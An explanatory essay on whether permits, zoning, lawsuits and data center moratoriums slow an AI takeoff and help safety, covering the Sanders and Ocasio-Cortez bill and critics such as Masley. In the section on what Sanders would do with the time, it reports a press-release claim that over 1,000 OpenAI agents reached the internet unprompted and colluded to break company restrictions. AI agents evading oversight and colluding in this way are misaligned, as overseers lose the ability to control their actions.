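# Permits, Property Rights and the Speed of AI Takeoff: Does Legal Friction Make the Transition Safer?

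## What legal friction is and how it could slow an AI takeoff

Legal friction is the delay or cost that ordinary law adds to building things. A company that wants to build a data center, a building full of computers that run artificial intelligence (AI), needs suitable zoning, permits for its generators, a contract for electricity and, in many places, a public hearing at which neighbors can speak. Power plants, transmission lines and chip factories face similar rules. Legislators wrote most of these rules for other purposes, such as protecting clean air, quiet neighborhoods and landowners' rights, but the rules also slow the construction that AI growth depends on. Some people who worry about advanced AI welcome the delay because it may give society more time to prepare. Others think it does nothing for safety or makes matters worse.

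### Takeoff, compute and the industrial explosion

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The shorter that period, the faster the takeoff. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence*, measured it from human-level AI to superintelligence. A report from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, uses an earlier starting point. It measures the time between AI being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and being able to automate all of them. A task counts only if there are enough running copies of the AI to replace every person who does it, so a shortage of data centers could lengthen the takeoff even if the AI became no harder to improve.

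Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems, which in practice means specialized chips in data centers. Training creates a model and takes months for the largest ones. Inference is running the finished model, either for users or for the developer's own research. Both need processors, memory, cooling and backup power. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), they are often limited more by whether enough electrical capacity is available at the right place and time than by how much electricity a country generates.

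Researchers disagree about how tightly compute limits a takeoff. AI research uses two inputs, the thinking of researchers and the compute for their experiments. If these are what economists call gross complements, so that more of one is of little use without more of the other, then scarce compute would hold back even a laboratory staffed by tireless AI researchers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines this possibility. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI ability that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI. The research organization Forethought describes the contrary case in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* In that case, AI systems might improve greatly on existing hardware through better algorithms, training methods and data, and limits on manufacturing would not slow them. People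 inside and outside the leading AI companies are now considering these questions. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) describe a physical counterpart to the intelligence explosion, an "industrial explosion" in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to begin after the intelligence explosion and to move more slowly at first, because physical work is harder to automate and a complex factory takes longer to build than a model takes to train. It would then speed up AI by adding energy and compute. Davidson and Hadshar present their work as a rough research note, and they acknowledge that regulation could slow the opening stage,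 in which AI directs human workers. Permits would affect an industrial explosion more directly than a software one, because nearly everything in it is a building, a machine or a power line.

### From a piece of land to a running data center

No single official can approve a US data center campus that will draw several hundred megawatts, roughly the demand of a mid-sized city. According to Ungovr's *United States*, an online guide to data center law, no federal statute creates a permit specifically for data centers, and federal law applies only to particular effects of a project, such as air pollution, stormwater and use of the interstate grid. State and local governments decide on the site. The Utah Legislature's *Overview of state and local approvals in Utah* (2026) names nine bodies that may take part in approvals there, but only the local land authority and the building and fire officials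 have a role in every project.

A data center developer often starts with a right to buy the land, so that it can walk away if approval fails. In many places, a data center that meets the existing zoning criteria is approved "by right", which means officials check the plans against written standards and cannot add conditions. The AI Now Institute's *Establish Conditional Use Permits* urges local governments to end by-right approval and require a special permit for every data center. Large campuses typically need a rezoning or a special permit already, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). In Utah, a planning commission must then hold a public hearing, while an application that fits the existing rules generally needs none. Elected officials usually have the final vote on a rezoning, so opponents can also vote them out. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed several council members who had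 supported a data center, according to *Harvard scholar: the data-center backlash is just getting started* (Mural, 2026).

Rodgers Consulting's *Data Center Development Approval Process* (2026) charts the steps for approval in Maryland. Rezoning takes 12 to 24 months, the preliminary plan 12 to 18, the site plan 6 to 9, and the detailed engineering plans another 6 to 9. Grading and building permits then take at most a few months each. Done one after another, these steps and an optional sketch plan take 48 to 77 months. A site that needs neither rezoning nor a sketch plan takes 27 to 41 months. Real projects can take less time because some steps overlap.

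The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions before making them. It applies to a data center only if the project involves such a decision, such as leasing federal land. Some states add their own review. Minnesota's does not approve or reject projects, but state and local agencies may not issue permits until it ends, according to Minnesota Business First Stop's *Minnesota Data Center Regulatory Guide*. In July 2025 President Trump signed an order to speed up federal permitting for data centers, including reviews under NEPA and the clean air and water laws. Lawyers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, expected court challenges to the order but had found none by March 2026.

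**Air permit.** Most large data centers keep diesel generators for power cuts, and some burn gas in on-site turbines as their main power supply. Both pollute, so both can need a Clean Air Act permit before construction. State and local agencies issue most of these permits, according to *Clean Air Act Resources for Data Centers*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). How strict the process is depends on how much the equipment could emit, which may be far more than it does emit. For an emergency generator, the EPA suggests assuming 500 hours of running a year. A developer can avoid the most demanding process by accepting an enforceable cap that keeps potential emissions below its threshold. Lawyers call a site with such a cap a synthetic minor source, as Gibson Dunn's *EPA Launches Clean Air Act Resource for Data Centers* explains.

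In Utah, the public gets at least 30 days to comment on a draft air permit and can request a hearing, and opponents can challenge the final decision in court. Some projects there must also measure local air quality before building, which can add about a year. ENR's *EPA May Allow Some Large Facility Pre-Construction* describes an EPA proposal to let companies install certain cement pads, wiring and piping before they receive a permit. The agency still listed this as a proposal in October 2026.

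**Grid connection.** The local utility signs the contract for electricity, and studies determine whether the wires can carry the load. Much of the country also has regional grid operators, whose rules need approval from the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC). States control siting and retail service. In June 2026 FERC ordered six grid operators to justify or change their rules for very large customers, and Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026) summarizes their replies. PJM, the operator for much of the mid-Atlantic and parts of the Midwest, proposed to study new power plants and new large customers together in a 12-month cycle, and to connect customers sooner if they can cut their use within five minutes of an instruction. Neighbors have less say over these matters than over zoning. Utah regulators, for example, handle large electricity contracts in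 a public docket, but state law requires no notice or comment period for the individual project. A developer that builds its own power plant faces other reviews. In Minnesota, for example, the state utilities commission must certify that a non-renewable plant above 50 megawatts is necessary and approve its site.

**Lawsuits.** Opponents can sue over most of these decisions, often on procedural grounds. In Stokes County, North Carolina, commissioners rezoned 1,800 acres for a data center in January 2026. They reversed the decision in April after environmental lawyers alleged procedural errors, approved a second application in September, and faced a new lawsuit by November (WHQR, *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project*, 2026). Small mistakes can cause delays. In December, a Michigan judge held up a township's rezoning hearing for the second time because officials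 had not sent written notice to local utilities (Smiley, *Mich. Zoning Act Violation Delays Data Center Public Hearing*, 2026).

Other suits fail quickly. Residents of Sangamon County, Illinois, sued in July over a permit the county board had approved 17 to 10, and a judge dismissed the case four months later, before trial (Raju 2026, *Judge dismisses county's first data center lawsuit*; WLDS, *Sangamon County data center lawsuit dismissed*). Because opponents can sue after a vote, another legal note on Mondaq advises developers to confirm that their approvals are final and can no longer be appealed.

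Landowners and developers also sue or threaten to sue, and in these cases property rights favor building. Two companies sued Loudoun County, Virginia, after it denied their applications for a data center and a substation (Key, *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, 2026). In Palm Beach County, Florida, a landowner's lawyer sent a letter objecting to requests for noise and heat studies and threatening to sue the county and its zoning director. Nine days later, the director approved a tripling of Project Tango's data center space, with conditions that the landowner disliked (WLRN, *Project Tango lawyer threatened county*, 2026). The timing does not prove that the threat decided the matter, but a county commissioner argued that it had corrupted the process and that the county should overturn the approval.

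### Where a delay takes effect

Training and inference need working chips, the chips need electricity, and the electricity needs a site to be delivered to. A refused rezoning stops the project at that location. A late air permit delays the generators and perhaps the gas plant, and a late grid connection can leave a finished data hall without power. Developers call the time between choosing a site and having electricity there the "time to power".

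Chips come near the end of this chain and are the easiest part to move. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, can send its chips to another building if it has one with spare power. Otherwise, it must train a smaller model, wait, or take compute away from its customers or researchers. Data centers already in operation keep running. Legal friction therefore affects a takeoff by leaving developers with less compute than they would otherwise have. How much this reduces capability depends on whether compute and the other inputs to AI research are complements, which is unsettled.

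A late permit also does not always delay a data center. Many reviews run at the same time, so an extra month in one delays the opening by a month only if nothing else takes longer. Suppose zoning takes 24 months and a gas turbine takes 36 to arrive. Six more months of hearings would not delay the opening, as long as the developer took the risk of ordering the turbine before zoning was approved.

The turbine in that example is in short supply, and shortages of turbines, chips and skilled labor delay the same projects that the law does. Legal delays, such as waiting for a hearing, are those that would end if every approval arrived tomorrow. Developers would still have to wait for transformers and electricians. Grid connection can involve both kinds of delay, because a developer may be waiting for an official study or for wires that nobody has built. Along the M4 motorway in West London, a cluster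 of data centers helped use up the local grid's spare capacity, which delayed other kinds of projects. Changing the connection rules could reorder the queue there, but clearing it would require new equipment.

The available evidence rarely separates legal causes of delay from physical ones. According to *Data Center Agglomeration and Power Infrastructure Capacity in the United States* (2026), power and grid capacity are the dominant constraint on where developers build. Helen Kou of the research firm BloombergNEF told Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, that projects were not moving from one stage to the next any faster despite the AI boom, and that developers blamed local obstacles such as permitting and limits on interconnection. Permitting is a legal obstacle, but interconnection limits are partly physical, and developers have an obvious reason to complain about permits. The law firm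 Foley & Lardner, cited in Bloomberg Law's *Data Center Boom Tested by Permitting Hurdles, Political Tension*, found that close to 48% of data center development in the United States fails or gets stuck during zoning and permitting. Foley & Lardner attributed this largely to poor alignment among developers, utilities and governments, which is a broader problem than the law.

### Why this is a peacetime question

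All of these steps are peacetime procedures. During the Second World War, the British government could direct workers into particular jobs. US officials ordered carmakers to stop producing civilian cars, and the US Army took land for the Manhattan Project, the program that built the atomic bomb, giving some families only weeks to move. Congress let the President set aside the usual rules on public contracts, and NEPA would not become law for almost three decades. A government that treated AI this way could override most of the approvals above. American law still contains emergency authorities, but officials have used them narrowly. In the hot weather of 2026, the Department of Energy issued emergency orders under which some data centers had to run their backup generators as a last resort, and the EPA did not count those hours against the normal limits. The orders helped maintain the power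 supply but did not choose building sites, assign electricians or take farmland.

### Friction, moratorium and deliberate pause

Public argument about slowing AI often confuses three things that differ in purpose and effect. Legal friction, in the sense used so far, is a by-product of legal decisions made for other reasons. The Michigan judge stopped the township's hearing over missing letters, and any effect on the supply of compute was incidental.

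A moratorium is a legal halt, usually temporary, on approving or building a class of projects. Someone has to vote for it or order it, and the delay is its purpose. Mural, who studies data centers and energy at Harvard, finds that local governments without data center rules often use short moratoriums to give themselves time to write them. State governments, including New York and Texas, have taken similar steps, according to AGC's *Data Center Zoning & Land Use Considerations*, a builders' association briefing. The usual reasons concern water, electricity, noise and land. In Hill County, Texas, commissioners voted 3 to 2 for a one-year halt on such grounds. A company with rights to buy 800 acres sued, arguing among other things that the halt had destroyed the value of its property without compensation. The county then replaced the moratorium with a new approval process. That process adds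 legal friction of its own, and K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Texas County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026) notes that its requirements may still be onerous.

A deliberate pause is a slowdown that developers or governments choose for safety reasons. A developer might delay a training run until its safeguards pass a test, or several governments might agree to limit the size of training runs. A pause can directly restrict the training or release of a model, whereas a county's building moratorium restricts only construction. A pause can also end when a condition related to the danger is met, while legal friction ends with the last approval or judgment and a moratorium ends when it expires or officials repeal it.

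The motives partly overlap. Mural sees "a desire to slow down" in the local resistance and connects it with wider unease about AI, so some people at a zoning hearing may well be there because of the technology and not the noise. Even so, evidence about one measure does not apply to another without further argument. For example, a blocked project reappearing in the next state is weak evidence about a pause that every developer has agreed to keep.

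People who accept these distinctions still disagree about how legal friction affects safety. Some hold that any construction delay, planned or not, gives researchers and governments more time to prepare before AI moves far beyond human ability. Others reply that permits limit construction, while the danger comes from models, which may keep improving on existing hardware. Advocates of faster construction argue that countries that are careful with AI should build more of it, so that the most capable systems are developed under their laws rather than those of less careful rivals. Others defend permits, hearings and property rights mainly as checks on what powerful companies and governments can do without other people's consent, whatever their effect on takeoff speed.

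## The case that delay in building buys useful time

The best-known defender of construction delay as a safety measure is Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont. In December 2025 he became the first national politician to call for a moratorium on data centers, according to WIRED (2026). Local campaigners, environmental groups and some AI safety writers also favor a halt, for reasons that only partly overlap with his. At full strength, the argument has four premises:

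1. The most capable AI models need very large data centers, which are hard to hide.
2. Developers cannot build these data centers without permission from governments that answer to voters.
3. Voters have few other ways to influence how fast AI develops, so withholding or delaying permission is worth doing.
4. Governments and researchers would use the extra time to make AI safer.

Someone who accepts these premises does not have to prove that a particular model is dangerous or trust a company to stop when it promised to. The developer needs officials' approval, and on this view a delay helps even if they eventually grant it.

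### Why opponents aim at buildings

Sanders relies heavily on the size of the sites. In a Senate speech in February, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), he said that four AI companies were spending about $670 billion on data centers in a single year. He described a Meta project in Louisiana as the size of Manhattan, with the electricity use of 1.2 million homes. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) calls data centers the most visible form of AI in many communities.

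However, a campaign can delay only the projects it knows about, and plans are easier to hide than buildings. *The Real Race for an AI Moratorium* (Ruddock, 2025) describes how residents of Tucson, Arizona, learned of a proposed Amazon data center only weeks before county officials voted to rezone the land. The developers had been talking to the county for more than a year under a nondisclosure agreement.

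Critics mostly question whether AI progress requires large sites, since it may continue on existing hardware. Few dispute that developers need permission from state and local governments. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* argues that Sanders's bill for a national halt is unnecessary because local governments can already refuse data centers. It cites Prince George's County, Maryland, which stopped issuing data center construction permits after a petition gathered over 20,000 signatures. The example also shows that residents have real power over construction, which the argument for delay requires.

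Those residents have no comparable say over what a company trains. Taylor Frazier McCollum, who started the Prince George's petition, told Ruddock that people needed to keep the "bit of leverage" they get from refusing an industry. Schneier on Security's *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important* (2026) acknowledges that opposing data centers may feel like the only tangible way to object to AI, but doubts that it affects the companies' main source of power.

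### The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act

Sanders introduced his bill, S. 4214, on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the House version, H.R. 9442, on June 24. LegiScan's bill-tracking entry, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), lists the two as the same.

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) treats a site as an AI data center if it meets either of two tests. A site of any size qualifies if it develops or runs AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. A site used for any purpose qualifies if its capacity or peak load exceeds 20 megawatts and it either delivers at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cools its hardware with liquid. A campus of several hundred megawatts is far above the 20-megawatt threshold. The bill also counts connected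 sites under common control as one data center, so a company could not get under the threshold by dividing a campus into small buildings.

From the day the Act took effect, nobody could begin or continue building or upgrading such a data center, though completed ones could keep running. The bill does not define "upgrading", but it counts server racks as part of a data center. If a court treated replacing old racks with newer ones as an upgrade, the halt would limit the compute in existing buildings as well as prevent new ones.

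The moratorium has no end date. Congress would first have to pass one or more laws ensuring three things:

- The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release, so that they do not threaten, among other things, "the future of humanity".
- Workers share in the economic gains, through policies that prevent job displacement and spread the companies' wealth.
- Later data centers do not raise electricity bills or harm the environment, receive no subsidies, and create union jobs. Affected communities can approve or reject each one.

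One of those laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. These conditions would guide a later Congress but not bind it, because Congress could repeal the Act by ordinary law at any time.

The last condition, which people often describe as a community veto, would require a future law to create that veto for data centers built or upgraded after the halt. The bill itself would not give any town a veto, and it does not say which communities count as affected or how they would decide.

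The bill would also require the Commerce Department to ban exports of chips, computers and related hardware for use in AI data centers, or for training or running AI at scale, to any country without comparable laws. Exports for other uses could continue. Congress has not yet written the laws that other countries' laws would be compared with, so it is hard to see which country would qualify at first. The sponsors' summary, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), presents the ban as a way to promote global coordination on AI safety. The ban would also close a way around the halt, because a company that could not build in Virginia might otherwise ship the same chips abroad.

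Sanders's Senate office called the AI Data Center Moratorium Act "a reasonable pause to the development of AI" (*Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026). That is only partly accurate, because the bill would not stop a developer from training more capable models in its existing data centers.

WIRED judged the bill highly unlikely to pass, and as of the end of August LegiScan had recorded no action in either chamber beyond referral to committees.

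### What Sanders would do with the time

In his February speech, Sanders said a moratorium would "give democracy a chance to catch up". He argued that Congress was far behind in understanding AI. He wanted time to make sure that AI benefits workers, is safe and effective, and does not damage the environment or raise electricity prices. He also wanted other countries to have time to work together on the risks.

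Loss of human control is one of those risks. Sanders told the Senate that experts including Hinton had warned him of a real chance that people could lose control to AI, partly because its makers do not fully understand how it reaches decisions. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that, at the bill's launch, Sanders said scientists had told him AI could soon surpass human intelligence and operate "beyond our control". The bill's findings quote Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will "wipe us out", as well as the 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

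The safety measure the bill asks Congress to write would address only some of these fears. Review before release would not prevent harm from a system that a company is still using in-house. Sanders's office described a case of this kind in a later press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published in September. It says that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. According to the release, the agents worked together to break the company's restrictions, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to find out.

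The September release announced a second bill, from Sanders and Representative Greg Casar of Texas, that deals with development directly. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a review process in place, and it would ban superintelligence permanently, with prison terms of up to 20 years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

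In a Senate speech on December 2, Sanders again asked for a pause and a ban. He also said that 46 of 47 communities had voted to halt or limit data center construction, according to Yeni Şafak's *Sanders calls artificial intelligence 'a national emergency' in Senate speech*. He seems to treat those votes as evidence that the public supports acting on AI, and to rely on a direct pause to deal with loss of control. If so, even the leading advocate of a construction halt does not think a halt is enough.

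### Why AI Now wants a federal halt

The AI Now Institute, a policy research group, supports local moratoriums but argues in *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* that they leave a collective action problem. A data center that connects to the grid in one town can raise bills for everyone the utility serves, but people in the next town have no vote on it. Developers who meet resistance may also move to a neighboring district with weaker protections. AI Now cites a project that met opposition in Memphis and moved across the state line, where it affected the same air and water.

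AI Now therefore proposes a time-limited national moratorium. During it, local governments, states and utility commissions would write rules that apply widely, so that developers would gain little by moving. AI Now also wants a clause to stop federal law from overriding stricter state or local rules. It lists the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill, S. 4214, as a strong example, although the bill has neither a time limit nor such a clause.

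AI Now bases this case on utility bills, air and water, and does not mention loss of control. The same reasoning applies more strongly to AI risk, because a utility's customers live in one region while a dangerous AI system could affect people anywhere. A national halt would therefore leave other countries free to build, just as a local halt leaves other counties free to build. The export ban in the Sanders bill addresses part of this problem, but it could not stop a country from building with hardware that US law does not reach.

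Moving the decision to Washington also weakens the idea that ordinary people control the pace through local land-use law. Under a national halt, a town that wanted a data center could not have one. Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute told Reason that the bill would deprive communities and states of their longstanding role in deciding what gets built. The bill calls for local approval once the halt ends, but until then residents could influence construction only through Congress.

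### Allies with different reasons

Much of the support for a halt has little to do with AI itself. The environmental group Food and Water Watch organized a letter to Congress from more than 230 groups. The letter, as quoted in WIRED, warned about "economic, environmental, climate and water security". Food and Water Watch later advised Sanders's office on the bill. Its policy director, Mitch Jones, told Noor that it was still undecided whether the industry could ever operate safely enough, so for him the halt might become permanent.

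Others want time to work out how to build. Julie Bolthouse of the Piedmont Environmental Council, a Virginia conservation group, told Ruddock that the utility in her area, Dominion Energy, had contracts to supply 47 gigawatts on a grid whose peak use is 23. She wants a pause on new demand while people work out how to meet it. One speaker in a discussion published by The Nation (2026) hoped communities would use their power to win better terms, such as steady electricity rates, well-paid teachers and affordable housing. Jacobin's *Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026) argues that the moratorium is a valuable demand because it can unite a cross-party working-class movement against technology billionaires.

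Polls suggest that household costs matter a great deal but cannot show how many opponents also fear AI. In a February survey that Noor cites, people compared pairs of data center issues and chose utility costs as the more concerning 64% of the time. The survey compared only data center issues, so it gives little evidence of how those worries rank against job losses or loss of control.

These differences affect how long the opposition would last. In March, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google signed a nonbinding agreement at the White House to pay the full cost of the energy and infrastructure their data centers need. If they kept to it, a resident worried about bills might reasonably drop her opposition, and construction would speed up without making any AI system safer. Someone worried about loss of control would want to halt even a quiet data center that used little water and paid for its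 own power, and would use the time for research on controlling advanced systems, testing before release and agreements between countries.

Some writers on AI safety forums think people worried about AI catastrophe should cooperate with data center opponents. They argue that opposing data centers gives the public a way to actually stop something, while proposals for technical regulation attract few voters. By joining the campaign, people worried about catastrophe could strengthen it and gain some influence over its demands. One suggestion is to ask a county commissioner who is drafting a data center ban to add a clause against releasing untested models in the county. The clause might not survive a legal challenge, but the dispute would make people think about what testing should involve. A more ambitious argument is that a law passed openly to prevent uncontrollable AI would give later legislators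 a reason to close its loopholes.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* similarly criticizes people worried about existential risk for raising the alarm before building a broadly appealing coalition. It argues that protests with conditional demands, such as asking chief executives to pause if everyone else does, can attract only a limited number of people.

Other safety writers think the alliance could backfire. A county ban may protect the neighbors but send the project somewhere with weaker law, leaving AI risk unchanged or worse. Sceptics also argue that legislators' attention is limited, and that safety advocates should use it to explain biological weapons and alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, and to build support in both parties. Local opposition already crosses party lines. For example, Republicans sponsored a state moratorium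 bill in Oklahoma. But *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from Ocasio-Cortez's House office, lists nine cosponsors for the federal bill, all Democrats.

Another worry is that the allies' concerns will crowd out AI safety in the public case for a halt. In an exchange under Asterisk's *Pausing isn't policy*, the article's author said that Sanders's public message led with electricity costs, the environment and jobs, while a reader pointed out that the bill's findings contain warnings of catastrophe. Sanders's statements support both readings. His February statement, *Yes. We Need a Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, discussed land, water and electricity first, but the first sentence of the March release contained a promise "to ensure the safety of humanity". Ocasio-Cortez's June release repeated much of the March summary but replaced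 "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". She also spoke of "existential harm" in the same release, so the change is weak evidence that safety is being crowded out.

The Sanders bill holds the coalition together by combining its demands. Congress would have to solve both the electricity problem and the safety problem to meet the bill's conditions, so each group has a reason to support the other's cause. The drawback is that a good law on loss of control would not restart construction unless Congress also agreed on union labor, subsidies and the distribution of wealth.

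## The case that blocking data centers misses the danger

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe still oppose blocking data centers. They want governments to act on AI, but they think local bans barely affect the dangerous part of the industry and may make better laws harder to pass.

Andy Masley makes the fullest version of this case in a 2026 essay. He belongs to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, and has worried about AI since 2016. He lists four dangers: people using AI as a weapon, a gradual shift to a society governed by AI processes that nobody can follow, a permanent totalitarian government, and AI systems that override human goals. He is better known for correcting claims about data centers. The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy institute, calls him "the most influential debunker of data center myths" in its introduction to a podcast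 episode, *Data Centers Are Fine, Actually* (Bateman and Masley, 2026). He calls his views on how the campaign affects AI safety speculative, but leans toward thinking the effect is neutral or somewhat negative.

### What opponents object to

Masley thinks most opponents object to what they believe data centers do to water, electricity bills and neighborhoods. If so, a vote against a data center doesn't show support for AI safety. The columnist Matthew Yglesias had expressed a similar view in February, in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real* (Yglesias, 2026).

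Masley's main evidence is a poll reported in Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*, which found that 71% of Americans oppose an AI data center near them. When Gallup asked opponents to explain why in their own words, half mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy, 14% expressed negative views of AI, and 13% raised specific concerns about it. Masley could not tell how far the last two groups overlapped, so he estimated that between 14% and 27% of opponents had AI-related reasons. He concluded that at least three quarters had not mentioned AI.

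That conclusion is too strong. Even by his upper figure, 73% of opponents gave no reason related to AI, and that figure is incomplete. Zeale's *Gallup finds most Americans oppose building AI data centers near them* lists a further 12% who worried about jobs or AI replacing workers. If none of the three groups overlapped, 39% of opponents gave a reason related to AI, so the poll supports a range of 14% to 39%. A clear majority still gave no such reason, so his main point holds.

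The answers also depend on how pollsters ask. In the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026), researchers asked people how much each of five factors had influenced them. Close to 80% of opponents had considered all five, including AI development. In answer to an open question, opponents most often used the words "water", "resources" and "environment". Many people may therefore be concerned about AI without it being their main reason for opposition. The researchers also asked people who did not support a local data center what one-time tax rebate would change their minds, although a rebate would do nothing to prevent loss of control of AI. The median answer was $10,000, and 22% wanted more than $1 million.

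Changes over time also support Masley's view. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that local opposition rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July, while the share of people who expected AI to harm the country stayed about the same. Heavy users of AI were also much less pessimistic about the technology than people who never used it, yet they opposed local data centers almost as often.

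Concern about AI has grown on some measures, but opposition to data centers has grown much more. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Heatmap, an energy and climate news outlet, found that opposition to building data centers nearby rose from just over 40% to more than 70% in less than a year, and that more than half of respondents held data centers largely responsible for rising electricity prices.

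Opponents who cite local effects have not necessarily experienced them. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) cites a Pew Research Center finding that living near an existing or planned data center makes little difference to people's views. Masley attributes the opposition largely to years of news coverage about water and power, some of it misleading. This weakens the idea that opponents are defending their own neighborhoods, but it does not mean they support AI safety.

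The surveys contain separate evidence of public demand for AI rules. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 68% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Someone arguing for limits on AI models could cite that figure instead of treating every objection to a data center as support for those limits.

### Training, inference and public access

Masley estimates that frontier training happens at perhaps a dozen campuses, mostly far from large groups of angry neighbors. The exception he names is Colossus, the Memphis site of Elon Musk's AI company xAI. He knows of no local block that has stopped one of these campuses. A blocked data center would more likely have served users than trained frontier models, so bans could make AI slower and more expensive for the public while developers kept training more capable models. He calls this a bad trade because people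 would have less chance to see for themselves what the models can do. He also cites computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's estimate that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI progress by about 5 to 10 hours.

The weak point in this argument is its division between training and inference. A developer short of compute can choose which to cut, and it might cut service to customers first, as Masley expects. But customers help pay for the next training run, and developers increasingly run their own models to do AI research. A long shortage of inference capacity could therefore slow the development of new models, though a few local refusals would not cause such a shortage.

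It also isn't clear that wider use makes people more careful about AI. Masley thinks watching the models improve is the easiest way to see why the risks matter. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to harm the country, compared with 29% of the heaviest users. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for party, age, education and other differences. It may exist because optimists use AI more, and someone can expect benefits while fearing a catastrophe. Even so, the survey provides no evidence that experience with chatbots makes people more worried.

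Masley says he could be badly wrong if the local campaigns lead to a national moratorium with strict export controls that limit China's ability to catch up. He writes that such a policy might be good governance of AI. The Sanders bill, with its export ban, resembles that policy, although Masley does not endorse the bill.

He and the bill's supporters therefore disagree partly about what will happen next. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026) reports that at least 15 states have considered pauses and at least 100 localities have approved them. It also reports that Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has called for a national moratorium. But it says the Sanders bill has relatively little traction in Congress, where members of both parties worry about losing ground to China. Most of the measures passed so far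 are local ones, which Masley expects to achieve little.

### Political credit and party labels

Masley imagines an election between a candidate who wants to regulate AI models to prevent catastrophe and one who wants to ban data centers. He suspects voters would see the second as tougher on AI. If a moratorium passed, its sponsor could claim to have dealt with AI, and a later proposal to regulate frontier models would look unnecessary. The companies would lose some building sites but still be free to train and release whatever they liked.

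Masley is unsure about this and acknowledges that legislators could pass both kinds of law. Sanders followed his data center bill with a proposal to ban superintelligence. But neither has become law, and the worry is about legislators who want to do one easy thing and move on. A legislature that halted data center construction and then rejected rules for AI models because it had already acted would be evidence for this worry, but Masley gives no such case.

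Other safety advocates, responding to Sanders's announcement in March, worried more about party labels. Many voters associate data center bans with complaints about water and energy, so opponents of AI regulation could present a Sanders moratorium as left-wing environmentalism and use the same label against any later proposal to control AI. These advocates point to the 2024 backlash against progressive politics among technology investors, which still influences federal AI policy. They would prefer a treaty against developing superintelligence, with international monitoring of compute.

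A party label does not fit the wider opposition to data centers very well. Heatmap reports that Republican men and supporters of Trump's political movement are among the voters most favorable to data centers, but even they are almost evenly split. In Wisconsin, a democratic socialist running for governor promised a statewide moratorium, while the leading Republican wanted to give towns and counties more power to stop projects. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's survey, 69% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans opposed local data centers. The gap was wider on regulation, with 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans agreeing that the government had done too little to regulate AI. A party label is therefore a greater danger to the federal bill, whose House cosponsors are all Democrats, than to the wider opposition.

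Proposing a moratorium that has no chance of passing could also help. It could widen the Overton window, the range of policies people regard as acceptable, and make a pause on dangerous AI development easier to discuss. Some of the bill's critics accept this. Ideally, they want the bill to alert Washington to the risks and then fail, without tying AI safety to one party. They also see some value in a halt of 6 to 12 months if it pushed major decisions into a later, more competent presidency.

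### Large sites are easier to watch

Training frontier models currently requires a few enormous campuses that give off a lot of heat. Masley considers this lucky because it helps outsiders know where the most important training happens. If opposition pushed developers to spread their chips among smaller buildings, governments would find it harder to tell where a dangerous model was being trained. Moving a campus abroad could also put it beyond the reach of US law.

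The rules adopted so far give companies some reason to build smaller. New York's pause, for example, covers state environmental permits for data centers that use at least 50 megawatts, according to Brookings. But whether developers would scatter frontier training depends on how well it works across many buildings and how much that costs. If a developer can easily build the same large campus in the next county, as Masley generally expects, the site remains visible and the ban has little effect on monitoring. If the developer can't, the ban has imposed a cost on it, which is what supporters of delay want. A rule that covers any site developing AI at scale, as the Sanders bill does, would reduce the incentive to divide a campus.

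Visibility also gives the public little protection unless a government acts on it, for example by requiring inspections of large training sites or limiting what developers do there. Such rules would be harder to enforce if training moved to scattered sites that are hard to find, so the argument matters most to people who want a treaty or licensing system based on compute.

### Bad statistics and the belief that AI is useless

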